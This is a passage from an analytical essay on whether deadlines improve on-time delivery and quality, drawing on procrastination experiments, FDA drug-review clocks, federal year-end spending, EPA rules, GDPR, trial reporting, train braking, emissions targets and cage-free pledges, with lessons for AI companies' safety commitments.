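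The New Zealand numbers are small, though, with 70 replies under the one-week deadline, 59 under the one-month deadline and 89 with none. On a simple comparison, a gap as large as the one between 70 and 59 would arise by chance about three times in ten. Knowles and colleagues report a much firmer result, but their method groups the letters by mailing, and three mailings are too few for it to be reliable. The gap between 59 and 89 is less likely to be due to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude only that a one-month deadline did worse than no deadline, and to treat the advantage of a week over a month as unproven.

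They suggest that people given a month seem to feel free to put the survey off, and that some then forget it. Replies in the first three days support this, with 21 under the one-month deadline, 34 under the one-week deadline and 41 with no deadline. Very few people without a deadline replied late, so unlimited time doesn't explain their higher total. People in that group may have read the letter as something to deal with right away. In a press release carried by Lab Manager, Maroš Servátka, one of the team, argued that a well-chosen deadline can signal that a task is urgent and important. By the same logic, a distant deadline could signal that the task isn't urgent or important.

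Taubinsky's experiment tested forgetting directly by also sending some people a reminder. Reminders raised completion by 31 percentage points under the long deadline, to 73%, and by 15 points under the short one, to 74%. The short deadline's whole advantage came from people who would otherwise have forgotten, and an email reminder prevented the same forgetting without giving anyone less time.

The length of a deadline doesn't always matter, even for small tasks. Damgaard and Gravert (2017) gave past donors to a Danish charity between two and 34 days to have a gift matched, and the length made no difference. People tended to give promptly or not at all. Knowles and Servátka (2015) also found no difference between deadlines of an hour, a day and a week in a laboratory experiment.

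The experiments suggest that a short deadline works best on jobs that people can do in one sitting and might otherwise forget. It has little effect or does some harm on jobs that take many hours or can go wrong. This pattern comes from comparing different studies, so it is only a reasonable guess. Signing an AI safety pledge or appointing a contact person resembles the five-minute survey. Securing model weights against theft is closer to the 75 hours, and nobody knows in advance how many hours it will take.

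### Quality and uncertain dates

These experiments give less evidence about quality than about completion. In the alphabetising task, a list was either right or wrong, so nobody could finish sooner by taking less care. That was possible in the proofreading replication, but among the people who submitted all three texts, those with different deadlines found similar numbers of mistakes, so weekly deadlines did not improve the work or visibly worsen it.

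People in that experiment who reported spending longer on a text found more mistakes, about 0.27 more per extra minute, or roughly eight more per extra half hour. But the type of deadline had no clear effect on how long they spent. A deadline tight enough to cut into working time would probably have lowered quality, but these deadlines left a week for a job of an hour or two. The replication therefore doesn't show what happens when a company has three weeks for an audit that needs three months.

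The experimenter also counted every mistake and paid for each one, so the experiment did not test Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about quality that nobody can measure.

In another experiment, reported in the preprint *The Timing of Suboptimality*, participants divided their time between a task with immediate rewards and one with delayed rewards. They came close to the mathematically best plan when they knew how long they had. When they didn't know, they spent too much of the early period on immediate rewards and tried to catch up too late. Capability-triggered commitments also have uncertain due dates, by design. If companies behave like these participants, they will work on the next release for too long and begin the safeguards when the trigger is already close. Estimating a date for each trigger, and revising it as test results come in, might reduce the problem.

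### From students to companies

Most participants in these experiments were students working alone for small sums, and they could quit whenever they liked. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise with fairly little consequence, so the high dropout rates may carry over to pledges like the ones at Seoul. They are less relevant to laws, which a company can't leave by losing interest. The penalties are also hard to compare. Two dollars a day is large next to 20 cents a mistake, while California's maximum fine is small for a large AI developer. But a company also has customers, investors and regulators who may remember a missed date, while the participants had no reputation at stake.

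A bigger difference is that people in organisations depend on colleagues. A safety evaluation may need engineers to prepare the model, outside testers to attack it and lawyers to approve the report. With a deadline, each of them knows when the others will be ready. That helps even if nobody procrastinates, and an experiment on people working alone can't detect it. A company can also move staff onto a late project, which a student working alone cannot do. For both reasons, the experiments may understate how much deadlines help organisations.

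Forgetting probably matters less in a company that has announced its date to the press, but overconfidence is more likely to affect companies too. The students had seen a sample list and knew that the job should take an hour or less, yet they still badly overestimated how much they would finish. A team running a new kind of safety test knows much less about how long its work will take. Colleagues might correct one another's optimism or share it.

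The experimenters also kept to their dates. Students could not lobby for an extension or hope to get one because enough of them had unfinished lists, so these results don't show how people prepare when they expect the deadline to move.

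## Government offices and projects working to a fixed date

When an office decides cases one after another, a fixed date reliably makes decisions pile up just before it. It is harder to establish whether those decisions are also worse, which seems to depend on how many staff the office has and on what anyone checks. The best evidence comes from American drug review, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked for decades without a deadline and then got one, and because a mistaken approval often comes to light later, when patients fall ill.

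### The drug-review clock

By the 1990s, critics usually complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs it was going to approve anyway. To speed up decisions, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 had drug companies pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to decide on applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or clearly improve on existing drugs, and 12 months for all others. Congress cut the 12 months to 10 in 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten.

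The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug falls between hard and soft. No law requires the agency to meet it, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the agency can still approve a drug late. But a poor record of meeting deadlines put at risk tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the deadlines for years, told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* that missing any one date mainly hurt the agency's reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups were watching.

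In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, month by month, how likely it was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, a waiting priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight its chances had dropped by a factor of nearly twelve, since a drug that is already late no longer counts towards the year's target. There was no such peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs the peak came in month 12, and it moved to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline there, which is strong evidence that the deadline affected when the FDA approved drugs.

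Drugs also reached the market sooner. KFF Health News reported that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. But the FDA's drug centre had grown too, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The same law set the date and provided money for staff, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the date.

The average can be 19 months under a 10-month deadline because the deadline covers only one round of review. The FDA can meet it by sending an application back to the company, which then answers the objections and starts another round. That is often the right decision, but it makes the share of deadlines met a poor measure of how soon patients get the drug.

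### The corrected safety figures

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had more safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or gained a boxed warning, the most serious kind of label warning, against 3% of the others.

The FDA objected that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official also said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own table, which lists 226 approvals outside the last two months, while Carpenter counted only 88 inside them. A more useful caution in the same table is that these two-month windows don't always match the FDA's goal date for an application.

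Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. He also put his data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* adds a version with data through 2007.

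| Version | Severe problems, approved in last two months | Severe problems, approved at other times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The gap stayed at about ten percentage points, but the ratio fell by more than half. In the corrected version, 15% of the 88 drugs is only about 13, so a few miscounted warnings can noticeably change the percentage. The FDA maintained that its own records showed no statistically significant gap.

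### Haste or difficult drugs

The drugs still under review in the last two months before the deadline may be the ones that are harder to judge. If reviewers approve the easy drugs early and argue about the rest until time runs out, the later problems come from the drugs themselves and would have occurred without a deadline.

The 2012 study tries to rule this out by adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. Among 337 drugs approved after review deadlines took effect, the odds of a later boxed warning were still 3.27 times as high for those approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and 1.5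 to 32 for withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues also matched each group of drugs with similar ones from the other group, and never found a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

The comparison group includes drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline. Those drugs were presumably hard to review too, which counts against difficulty as the whole explanation. But many of them had gone back to the company and through another round of review, often with new data, so they may have done better because the FDA knew more about them. That would still show that more time helps, but not that the reviewers who met their deadline were careless.

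Carpenter and colleagues accept that they can't rule out hidden differences between drugs, such as what reviewers thought of them, which no statistical control captures. But they offer a plausible mechanism. Reviewers settle the wording of the label at the end, so a deadline could make them rush it, and a badly worded label is the kind of mistake that a later boxed warning corrects. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finalise labels. The agency also consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines.

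Nine years after the first dispute, FDA staff returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), using an internal database of 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards. According to Mezher's summary in *FDA Officials* (2017), how close a drug's approval came to its goal date did not predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Drugs given priority review, however, had about 3.5 times the risk of a later boxed warning. The team concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

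That database probably recorded the goal dates better than Carpenter's two-month windows did. But only 11 of the 219 drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 gained boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also leaves out the first five years of the clock, when the FDA was still getting used to it. The economist Clark Nardinelli, who co-wrote the study, had also written the agency's 2008 reply to Carpenter, so each side has mostly been checking its own earlier position. A modest loss of safety looks more likely than none, but the data on drug review deadlines can't settle the question.

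A loss of safety would not show that the drug review deadlines were a mistake, because patients benefit from getting an effective drug a year earlier. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of the deadlines may have outweighed the harm.

### Rushes without a deadline

Drug regulators also bunch their decisions without being told to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6% fell in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals were 45.5% more common in the last ten days of a month than earlier in the month. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

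Cohen and colleagues know of no calendar-year target at any of these agencies, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. They attribute the pattern to reviewers wanting to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, and drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar excess. The American estimate for December is only marginally significant with all the controls included, but the American month-end and European December estimates are statistically stronger.

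This is a better test of haste than the review clock, because a drug doesn't become harder to assess as Christmas approaches. Regulators don't seem to have saved their most complicated cases for December, since Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Companies timing their applications to get a lax review don't seem to explain the result either. To get a December decision date, they would have applied in February for an ordinary drug or in June for a priority one, but drugs due for a decision in December had no more reported side effects than the rest. The excess appeared only in drugs that regulators actually approved that month.

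Workload seems to be part of the cause. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports in the American data. An office that had more reviewers or spread its cases more evenly might therefore meet the same dates with less harm.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate what the rush costs. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, other drugs average 1,200 reports each, and about 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives

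77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

With other assumptions the figure rises to 9,000. Both numbers are somewhat uncertain, because a report that a patient died after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug caused the death. The calculation also leaves out the people the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, as Cohen and colleagues concede they may be, a laxer review could do good overall, but there would be no reason to limit it to December.

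One remedy they suggest is to hold drugs approved in the rush for a final look in early January, before the drugs go on sale. A company that finishes a safety evaluation on the last permitted day could similarly have someone repeat the doubtful parts before it releases the model.

### The last week of the budget year

Most American federal agencies must commit their yearly budget by 30 September or return what is left to the Treasury. This is a hard deadline for committing money rather than for finishing work.

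Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the budget year as in an average week before it. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told them that at nine in the evening every 30 September, when the budget year had just ended on the East Coast, he got a call asking whether he could use any money in the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, spending on small contracts rose by an extra 75% in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the budget year.

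Liebman and Mahoney checked whether the late money was badly spent by using a public database that rated 686 large IT projects from 0 to 10. Of the money committed in the last week, 48.7% went to projects scoring below 4, compared with 8.6% of the money committed earlier. By number of projects, the shares were 10.6% and 5.7%, so a few very large failures account for much of the difference. After controlling for agency, year and type of project, the odds of a lower score were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as high for last-week spending. The version published in 2017 puts the increase at 2.3 times or more, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

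The drop was about as large between projects that the same purchasing office had started at different times of year, so it probably wasn't due to disorganised officials who both buy badly and buy late. Officials who had joined the agency within the past three years, and so had often not been there when a project began, gave late projects similarly low scores. Memories of the September rush therefore probably don't explain the low ratings either.

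Each score combined the project's record on budget, its record on schedule, and a rating of its prospects by the agency's chief information officer, who heads its technology. The September projects did no worse than others on budget or schedule, and their overall scores were lower only because the officers rated them lower. Project managers could reset a milestone after missing it, so a troubled project could still be on time by its latest schedule.

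Liebman and Mahoney can't say how much of the damage came from haste and how much from agencies buying things they didn't much need. There are some signs of haste. Contracts open to competition were 1.7 percentage points more likely to attract only one bidder in the last week, on a base of about 20%, perhaps because there was no time to wait for others.

The Justice Department is allowed to carry unspent IT money into the next year, and it showed neither a September spike in IT spending nor a drop in quality. This is weak evidence on its own because it comes from one agency with few contracts, but it fits the option-value argument against strict cut-offs. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulation, even a three-month grace period would bring almost three quarters of the benefit of letting agencies keep unspent money indefinitely.

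### When an agency owes a rule

Unlike a drug decision, which is one of many similar jobs, writing a regulation is a single large job, and agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets for it much less often. In 1985, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only about 14% of its deadlines from Congress. Agencies have since missed deadlines on many other subjects, including AI.

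Government offices are often given a deadline without the staff to meet it. In 1988 Congress gave the EPA ten years to reassess 700 pesticide substances. As Carpenter and colleagues note, later laws added more deadlines. Those laws also added fees to help pay for the work.

Gersen and O'Connell explain in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that when someone sues an agency over a missed deadline, the court often agrees that the agency broke the law, but the remedy is harder to settle. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency doesn't lose its power to act merely because it is late. Otherwise the public would lose what Congress had ordered. So the usual remedy is an order to do the work, often by a new date that the two sides negotiate.

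Some courts won't order an agency to act even when it has missed a legal deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a maker of generic drugs complained that the FDA was taking far longer than the 180 days the law allowed. The appeals court in Washington agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order a decision. It reasoned that, with the same number of reviewers, an order would only move Barr to the front of the queue and delay everyone else. Another appeals court took the opposite view in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), holding that a judge must order an agency to act when it misses a date set by Congress.

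Congress misses its own deadlines as well. Between 2000 and 2009 it never finished all its yearly spending bills by the start of the budget year, according to Liebman and Mahoney. When it is late, it usually passes a stopgap that keeps spending at the previous year's level, which leaves little pressure to finish quickly.

In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress listed groups of hazardous waste and gave them deadlines running from November 1986 to May 1990. If the EPA had not set treatment standards for a group by the last date that applied to it, companies could no longer dispose of that waste on land. Chemical and waste companies therefore needed the EPA to finish the standards so that they could stay in business.

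The EPA issued its rule on solvents and dioxins in November 1986, just before the first ban would have taken effect, and signed the last of the main rules on 8 May 1990, the final day. For two groups of wastes with dates in 1988 and 1989, the law provided only a milder restriction until 1990, and the EPA let some of those wastes go past their date without a standard. It seems to have worked hardest to meet the dates where missing them would have had the most severe consequences.

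Missing other dates in the same law had no automatic consequence. Congress gave the EPA 15 months to decide whether to list the wastes of several industries as hazardous. The agency missed that date, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued in 1989. The settlement set new dates, which the parties revised several times. The EPA made its decision on waste from making dyes and pigments in 2005, 19 years late.

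This comparison is closer than most because the same agency was working under the same statute, but it is still not a fair experiment. Congress may have attached the bans to the work it cared about most, and the EPA may have met those dates by taking staff from the listing decisions.

The bans also guaranteed only that some standard would exist. In *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1992), the appeals court in Washington rejected parts of the May 1990 rule, mainly because they let companies dilute certain wastes instead of treating the hazardous chemicals in them, as the law required.

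## Companies facing legal dates and public pledges outside AI

Companies aren't reliably better at meeting legal deadlines than voluntary ones. Organisations that run clinical trials in the United States risk fines of up to $10,000 a day if they fail to publish results within a year, yet they published on time for only 41% of trials. Among companies that set themselves emissions targets for 2020, 61% reported meeting them, though they faced no penalty for failure. These figures don't show that pledges work better, because companies choose how much to pledge, but they do suggest that a legal deadline backed by a fine isn't enough to ensure delivery.

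Researchers or campaigners have also tracked compliance with a European privacy law and an automatic braking rule for American railways, and whether food companies kept their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

### Privacy policies and tracking in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, gave companies two years to prepare. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. A website that handles personal data must explain how it does so, usually in a privacy policy, and needs a legal ground, such as consent, for tracking visitors.

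In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) scanned the 500 most popular websites in each EU country, 6,759 sites in total, from January to October 2018. Half of the sites updated their privacy policies in the few weeks before the GDPR deadline. Between January and the end of May, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice (a banner about the small files that sites use to recognise visitors) rose from 46.1% to 62.1%.

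Progress almost stopped after that. From June to November, the two shares rose by only 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points, although 931 sites still had no policy and the law now applied to them. Companies seem to have responded more to the approaching date than to the legal duty itself.

The amount of tracking didn't change significantly. Sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January and set about 5.4 cookies from other companies both just before and just after the date. Only 37 sites began to wait for explicit consent before tracking anyone. The average policy grew from 3,044 words in March to 3,603 in late May, although the law requires concise notices. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, rose from 7% to 19.2%. Most sites described their practices at greater length but continued them.

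Automated scans of this kind never click "accept". *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that they miss trackers that load only after a visitor consents, so they can report a fall in tracking that real visitors don't experience. This flaw makes the finding here stronger, because the scans would have shown a fall if many sites had begun to wait for consent, and they showed none.

Cost is a more likely explanation than the hidden work that worried Holmstrom and Milgrom, since anyone with the right software can count trackers from outside. A lawyer can rewrite a policy in a week, but removing trackers may reduce a site's advertising income. Degeling and colleagues also found that opting out of other companies' cookies requires those companies to cooperate. Regulators had imposed no large fines by the time the scans ended, and France fined Google €50 million only afterwards, in January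 2019.

Adoption of one security practice did speed up around the date. The share of sites that encrypt their connections by default rose by 3.9 points between early May and June, about twice the usual monthly rise. But the share had already been rising for months and kept rising afterwards, so the date probably led companies to do some work sooner that they would have done anyway.

### Clinical trial results

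A 2007 US law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial, which may be a company, a university or a government agency, to post the results on a public registry within a year of collecting the main data. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a clearer rule took effect in January 2017. The first results under that rule were due a year later.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% in total. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018, and it was lowest for the US government's own trials, at 31.4%.

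Trial reporting rose steeply as the due date approached, especially among companies. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than universities or government sponsors to leave it unreported. The date strongly affected sponsors who were aiming for it but had much less effect on those who had missed it, similar to what happened with the websites.

DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found results on the registry to be generally good and often more complete than journal articles, though they didn't assess quality themselves.

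They estimated that the FDA, which enforces the rule, could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no sign that it had collected any. The FDA's public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, includes eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more notices from October.

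The procedure itself weakens the date. The FDA can fine a sponsor only after sending a formal notice and waiting 30 days for a correction. A sponsor that ignores the one-year limit therefore risks no fine until a letter arrives, and it can still avoid one by acting then. In March 2026 more than 3,000 trials appeared to lack results or to be stuck in the registry's quality check. If we set the eight notices against those trials, the chance of a notice is about 0.3%. Even if every notice led to the full fine, $10,000 a day would then be worth

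$10,000 × 8 / 3,000 ≈ $27 a day

to a sponsor deciding whether to bother. This is rough, since the notices cover five years and the overdue trials are a single count, but the true figure is probably lower because no notice has yet led to a fine.

The letters seem to work. In a reply to campaigners, the FDA (2024) wrote that sponsors had resolved all of the first five formal notices, and it called its preliminary warnings "very effective". UAEM, the student-led group that had petitioned the agency, also reports that the notices brought compliance. It wanted at least 250 preliminary letters a year, but the FDA refused to commit to a number. The agency had sent only 232 since 2013, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026).

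The FDA sends so few for practical reasons. Anyone can see that a trial's results are missing from the registry, but staff have to check by hand, partly from confidential documents, whether the law covers that trial. A fine also requires evidence, witnesses and possibly a hearing and two appeals.

The FDA (2026) says that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the rule have not reported results. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, mostly blame broken processes, such as staff leaving without handing over the task or a sponsor that no longer exists. The Oxford figures give this explanation some support. After adjusting for other differences, the sponsors with the most trials had nearly 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest, perhaps because they have staff assigned to reporting.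 If forgetting is the main problem, the reminders that the FDA sent to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers in March may do more good than a few fines.

### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control automatically stops a train before it can crash or derail. In 2008 Congress required railways to have it running by the end of 2015. This was much harder than writing a policy or filing results, because railways share tracks and each company's trains had to work with the others' equipment.

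*Positive Train Control*, a September 2015 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 20 of the 29 railways it examined expected to finish one to five years late. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time. At a U.S. Senate hearing three years later, the committee's chairman, John Thune, recalled reports that no railway could meet the deadline and that many were considering halting service. About two months before the original deadline, Congress postponed it to the end of 2018. The postponement model predicts that lawmakers will give way in this situation, because nearly every railway was unready and enforcing the law could have stopped the trains.

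Under the new law, a railway could get up to two more years, but only if it had met certain milestones by the end of 2018. For freight railways, one milestone was to have the system running on half of the route miles that needed it. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, published quarterly progress reports. GAO pointed out that the agency had no power to extend the date beyond 2020.

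Railways soon began to treat the end of 2018 as the deadline to qualify for an extension. In March of that year, the system was operating on only 45% of track owned by freight railways and 24% of track owned by passenger railways, according to Insurance Journal (2018). By autumn, the regulator considered nine commuter railways at risk of missing even the milestones. Almost all of the 42 railways got the two-year extension, Progressive Railroading reported. By the end of 2019, more than three quarters were in advanced testing or had finished on their own tracks. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the system was running on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

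By 2020, unlike in 2015, most railways were nearly ready, so Congress could have held the last few to the date without shutting down the network. The milestones probably helped get them ready, because a railway that had done nothing by 2018 would have lost its extension. The rule that the regulator couldn't grant another extension seems a weaker explanation, since only Congress could move the date in 2015 too, and it did.

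The extra time may have mattered just as much. In 2015 most of the railways estimated that they would finish between 2016 and 2020, and they did finish by 2020, so they may have met the last deadline because it finally gave them enough time. However, in 2018 GAO still questioned whether the railways and the regulator were ready for 2020, and large projects often overrun even their revised schedules. The deadline probably added some pressure, but there were no railways without a deadline to compare them with.

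The first postponement also did harm that a count of completed railways does not show. In December 2017 a passenger train derailed at DuPont, Washington, after taking a curve too fast. The derailment was later cited at a U.S. Senate hearing as an example of the accidents that the system can prevent.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Unlike railways and trial sponsors, companies that promise to cut emissions can drop the promise. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) reported a failure and 320 (30.7%) stopped mentioning the target without reporting how it ended.

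When 2020 came, the financial statements of the airline Finnair didn't mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). They included two new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Leaving out the vanished targets makes the record look much better than it was. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's published emissions, 63.2% of the vanished targets would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320, the failures would number

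88 + 0.632 × 320 ≈ 290

or 28% of the companies instead of 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. The companies concerned had also been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years.

Even so, some companies that dropped a target replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as those that met theirs. The number of targets met therefore partly reflects how easy the targets were and how willing companies were to report on them.

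Jiang and colleagues found no significant overall penalty for missing the targets in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings. Yet when companies first announced the targets, years before anyone could know whether they would meet them, their press coverage became more favourable and their ratings rose.

The press reported only three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, but only a third of the sustainability reports from companies that failed did so. In the days around the articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell 5.8% and 4.2% more than expected from market movements. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that publicity can lower a company's share price, and that the companies that get this publicity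 are the ones that admit failure.

Disclosure rules may not stop targets from disappearing. In countries that require companies to publish environmental information, 34% of the companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it publicly. They also raise the possibility that companies elsewhere report successes less accurately. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the rules caused the disappearances.

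Such promises remain popular despite the lack of consequences. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reported that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had disclosed a climate target by 2025.

### Cage-free eggs

Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens have no legal penalty either, but animal welfare groups negotiate them, publish them and keep asking companies about their progress. Companies made most of these pledges from 2015 onwards, and more than 1,000 were due in 2025. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that, by February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier, compared with 93% of those due in 2024. The rate for 2025 alone must be below 64%, because companies had kept most of the older pledges.

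Part of that gap may exist because the count includes work finished late, and companies with earlier deadlines have had at least a year longer to finish. Some of the 2025 pledges were also less realistic from the start, since many companies picked a standard date under pressure from campaigners without working out how long the change would take. Large American restaurant and convenience store chains took 6.57 years on average to make the change.

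The count isn't fully independent. Faunalytics is a research nonprofit that advises animal advocates, and its numbers come from Chicken Watch, a database that campaigners run. The campaigners count a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, and they check the claim using company documents, suppliers or outside audits. Campaigners might want to advertise their successes, but they also gain from exposing companies that fall behind, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

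About 46% of American laying hens are now cage-free, up from 6% in 2015, but one researcher estimated that meeting companies' cage-free pledges would require 75%. The pledges don't explain all of the increase, because ten states have banned cages for hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Still, a study of 44 countries found that each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of cage-free hens, after accounting for such laws.

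The same campaigners also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which has five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space, better slaughter methods and slower-growing breeds. Companies had fulfilled only 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such a commitment hadn't publicly reported any progress. According to Faunalytics, the results differ because the campaign is newer, it requires several changes at once, and slower-growing breeds cost producers more.

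Companies sometimes try to drop a cage-free egg pledge quietly. The hotel group Radisson removed its 2025 deadline, but campaigners noticed and criticised it by name, according to Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) says campaigners will name companies in three separate reports, one each for caterers, packaged food brands and restaurants. Such criticism doesn't always work. Marriott and Burger King postponed earlier pledges, due in 2015 and 2017, according to Open Philanthropy.

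### What separates the cases

| Case and date | Who checked | What followed a miss | What companies and other sponsors delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, May 2018 | National regulators | No large fine in the first months | Policies on 84.5% of popular sites, but as much tracking as before |
| US trial results, a year after the main data | FDA and outside researchers | A few letters and no fines | 40.9% on time, 63.8% in total by September 2019 |
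| US train braking, 2015, then 2018, then 2020 | The regulator, every quarter | Two extensions, the second with conditions | Little by 2015, much of the freight network by the end of 2018, everything by the end of 2020 |
| Emissions targets, 2020 | Nobody systematically | No detectable penalty in most cases | 60.8% met, 8.5% missed, 30.7% vanished |
| Cage-free eggs, 2025 or earlier | Campaign groups | Public criticism | 64% by February 2026 |

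Companies did better where the task was a single change that outsiders could confirm. They rewrote privacy policies but kept the trackers, and they fulfilled far more egg pledges than chicken pledges. But the simpler task was probably also cheaper in both pairs, so the cases can't separate the effect of checking from that of cost. An easily checked output also isn't enough, since sponsors were late with most trial results even though anyone can look up whether a trial has results on the registry.

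None of the five cases shows what regular fines would achieve, because no authority imposed them during the periods studied. The closest evidence comes from the trial rule, under which most results were late despite a general threat of very large fines. A personal letter with 30 days to respond seems to have worked nearly every time, but the FDA chose whom to write to and issued very few formal notices.

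Regular progress reports before the final date had opposite effects on the railways and on the companies with emissions targets. A railway that was behind could see that it might lose its extension, and it was still bound by the law. If a company saw that it was likely to miss its emissions target, it could stop mentioning the target. Interim reporting probably helps only if someone keeps a list of the original promises and asks about the missing ones, as the egg campaigners do. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials by name because the FDA doesn't publish such a list.

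A legal duty has the advantage of still applying after a missed deadline. The railways still had to install the brakes after two extensions, and the sponsor of an overdue trial still has to report. This may matter more for safety work than punctuality does, at least where late work is still useful.

The trial registry also comes close to a fair test of a legal date, in which the task stays the same and only the duty differs. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials that a law or a public funder required to report. UK universities had almost no legal duty to use the American registry, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of their due trials there had no results. The groups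 also differ in other ways, and some of the British results may be available elsewhere. Still, the gaps are large enough to suggest that the duty increases reporting even when nobody pays a fine.

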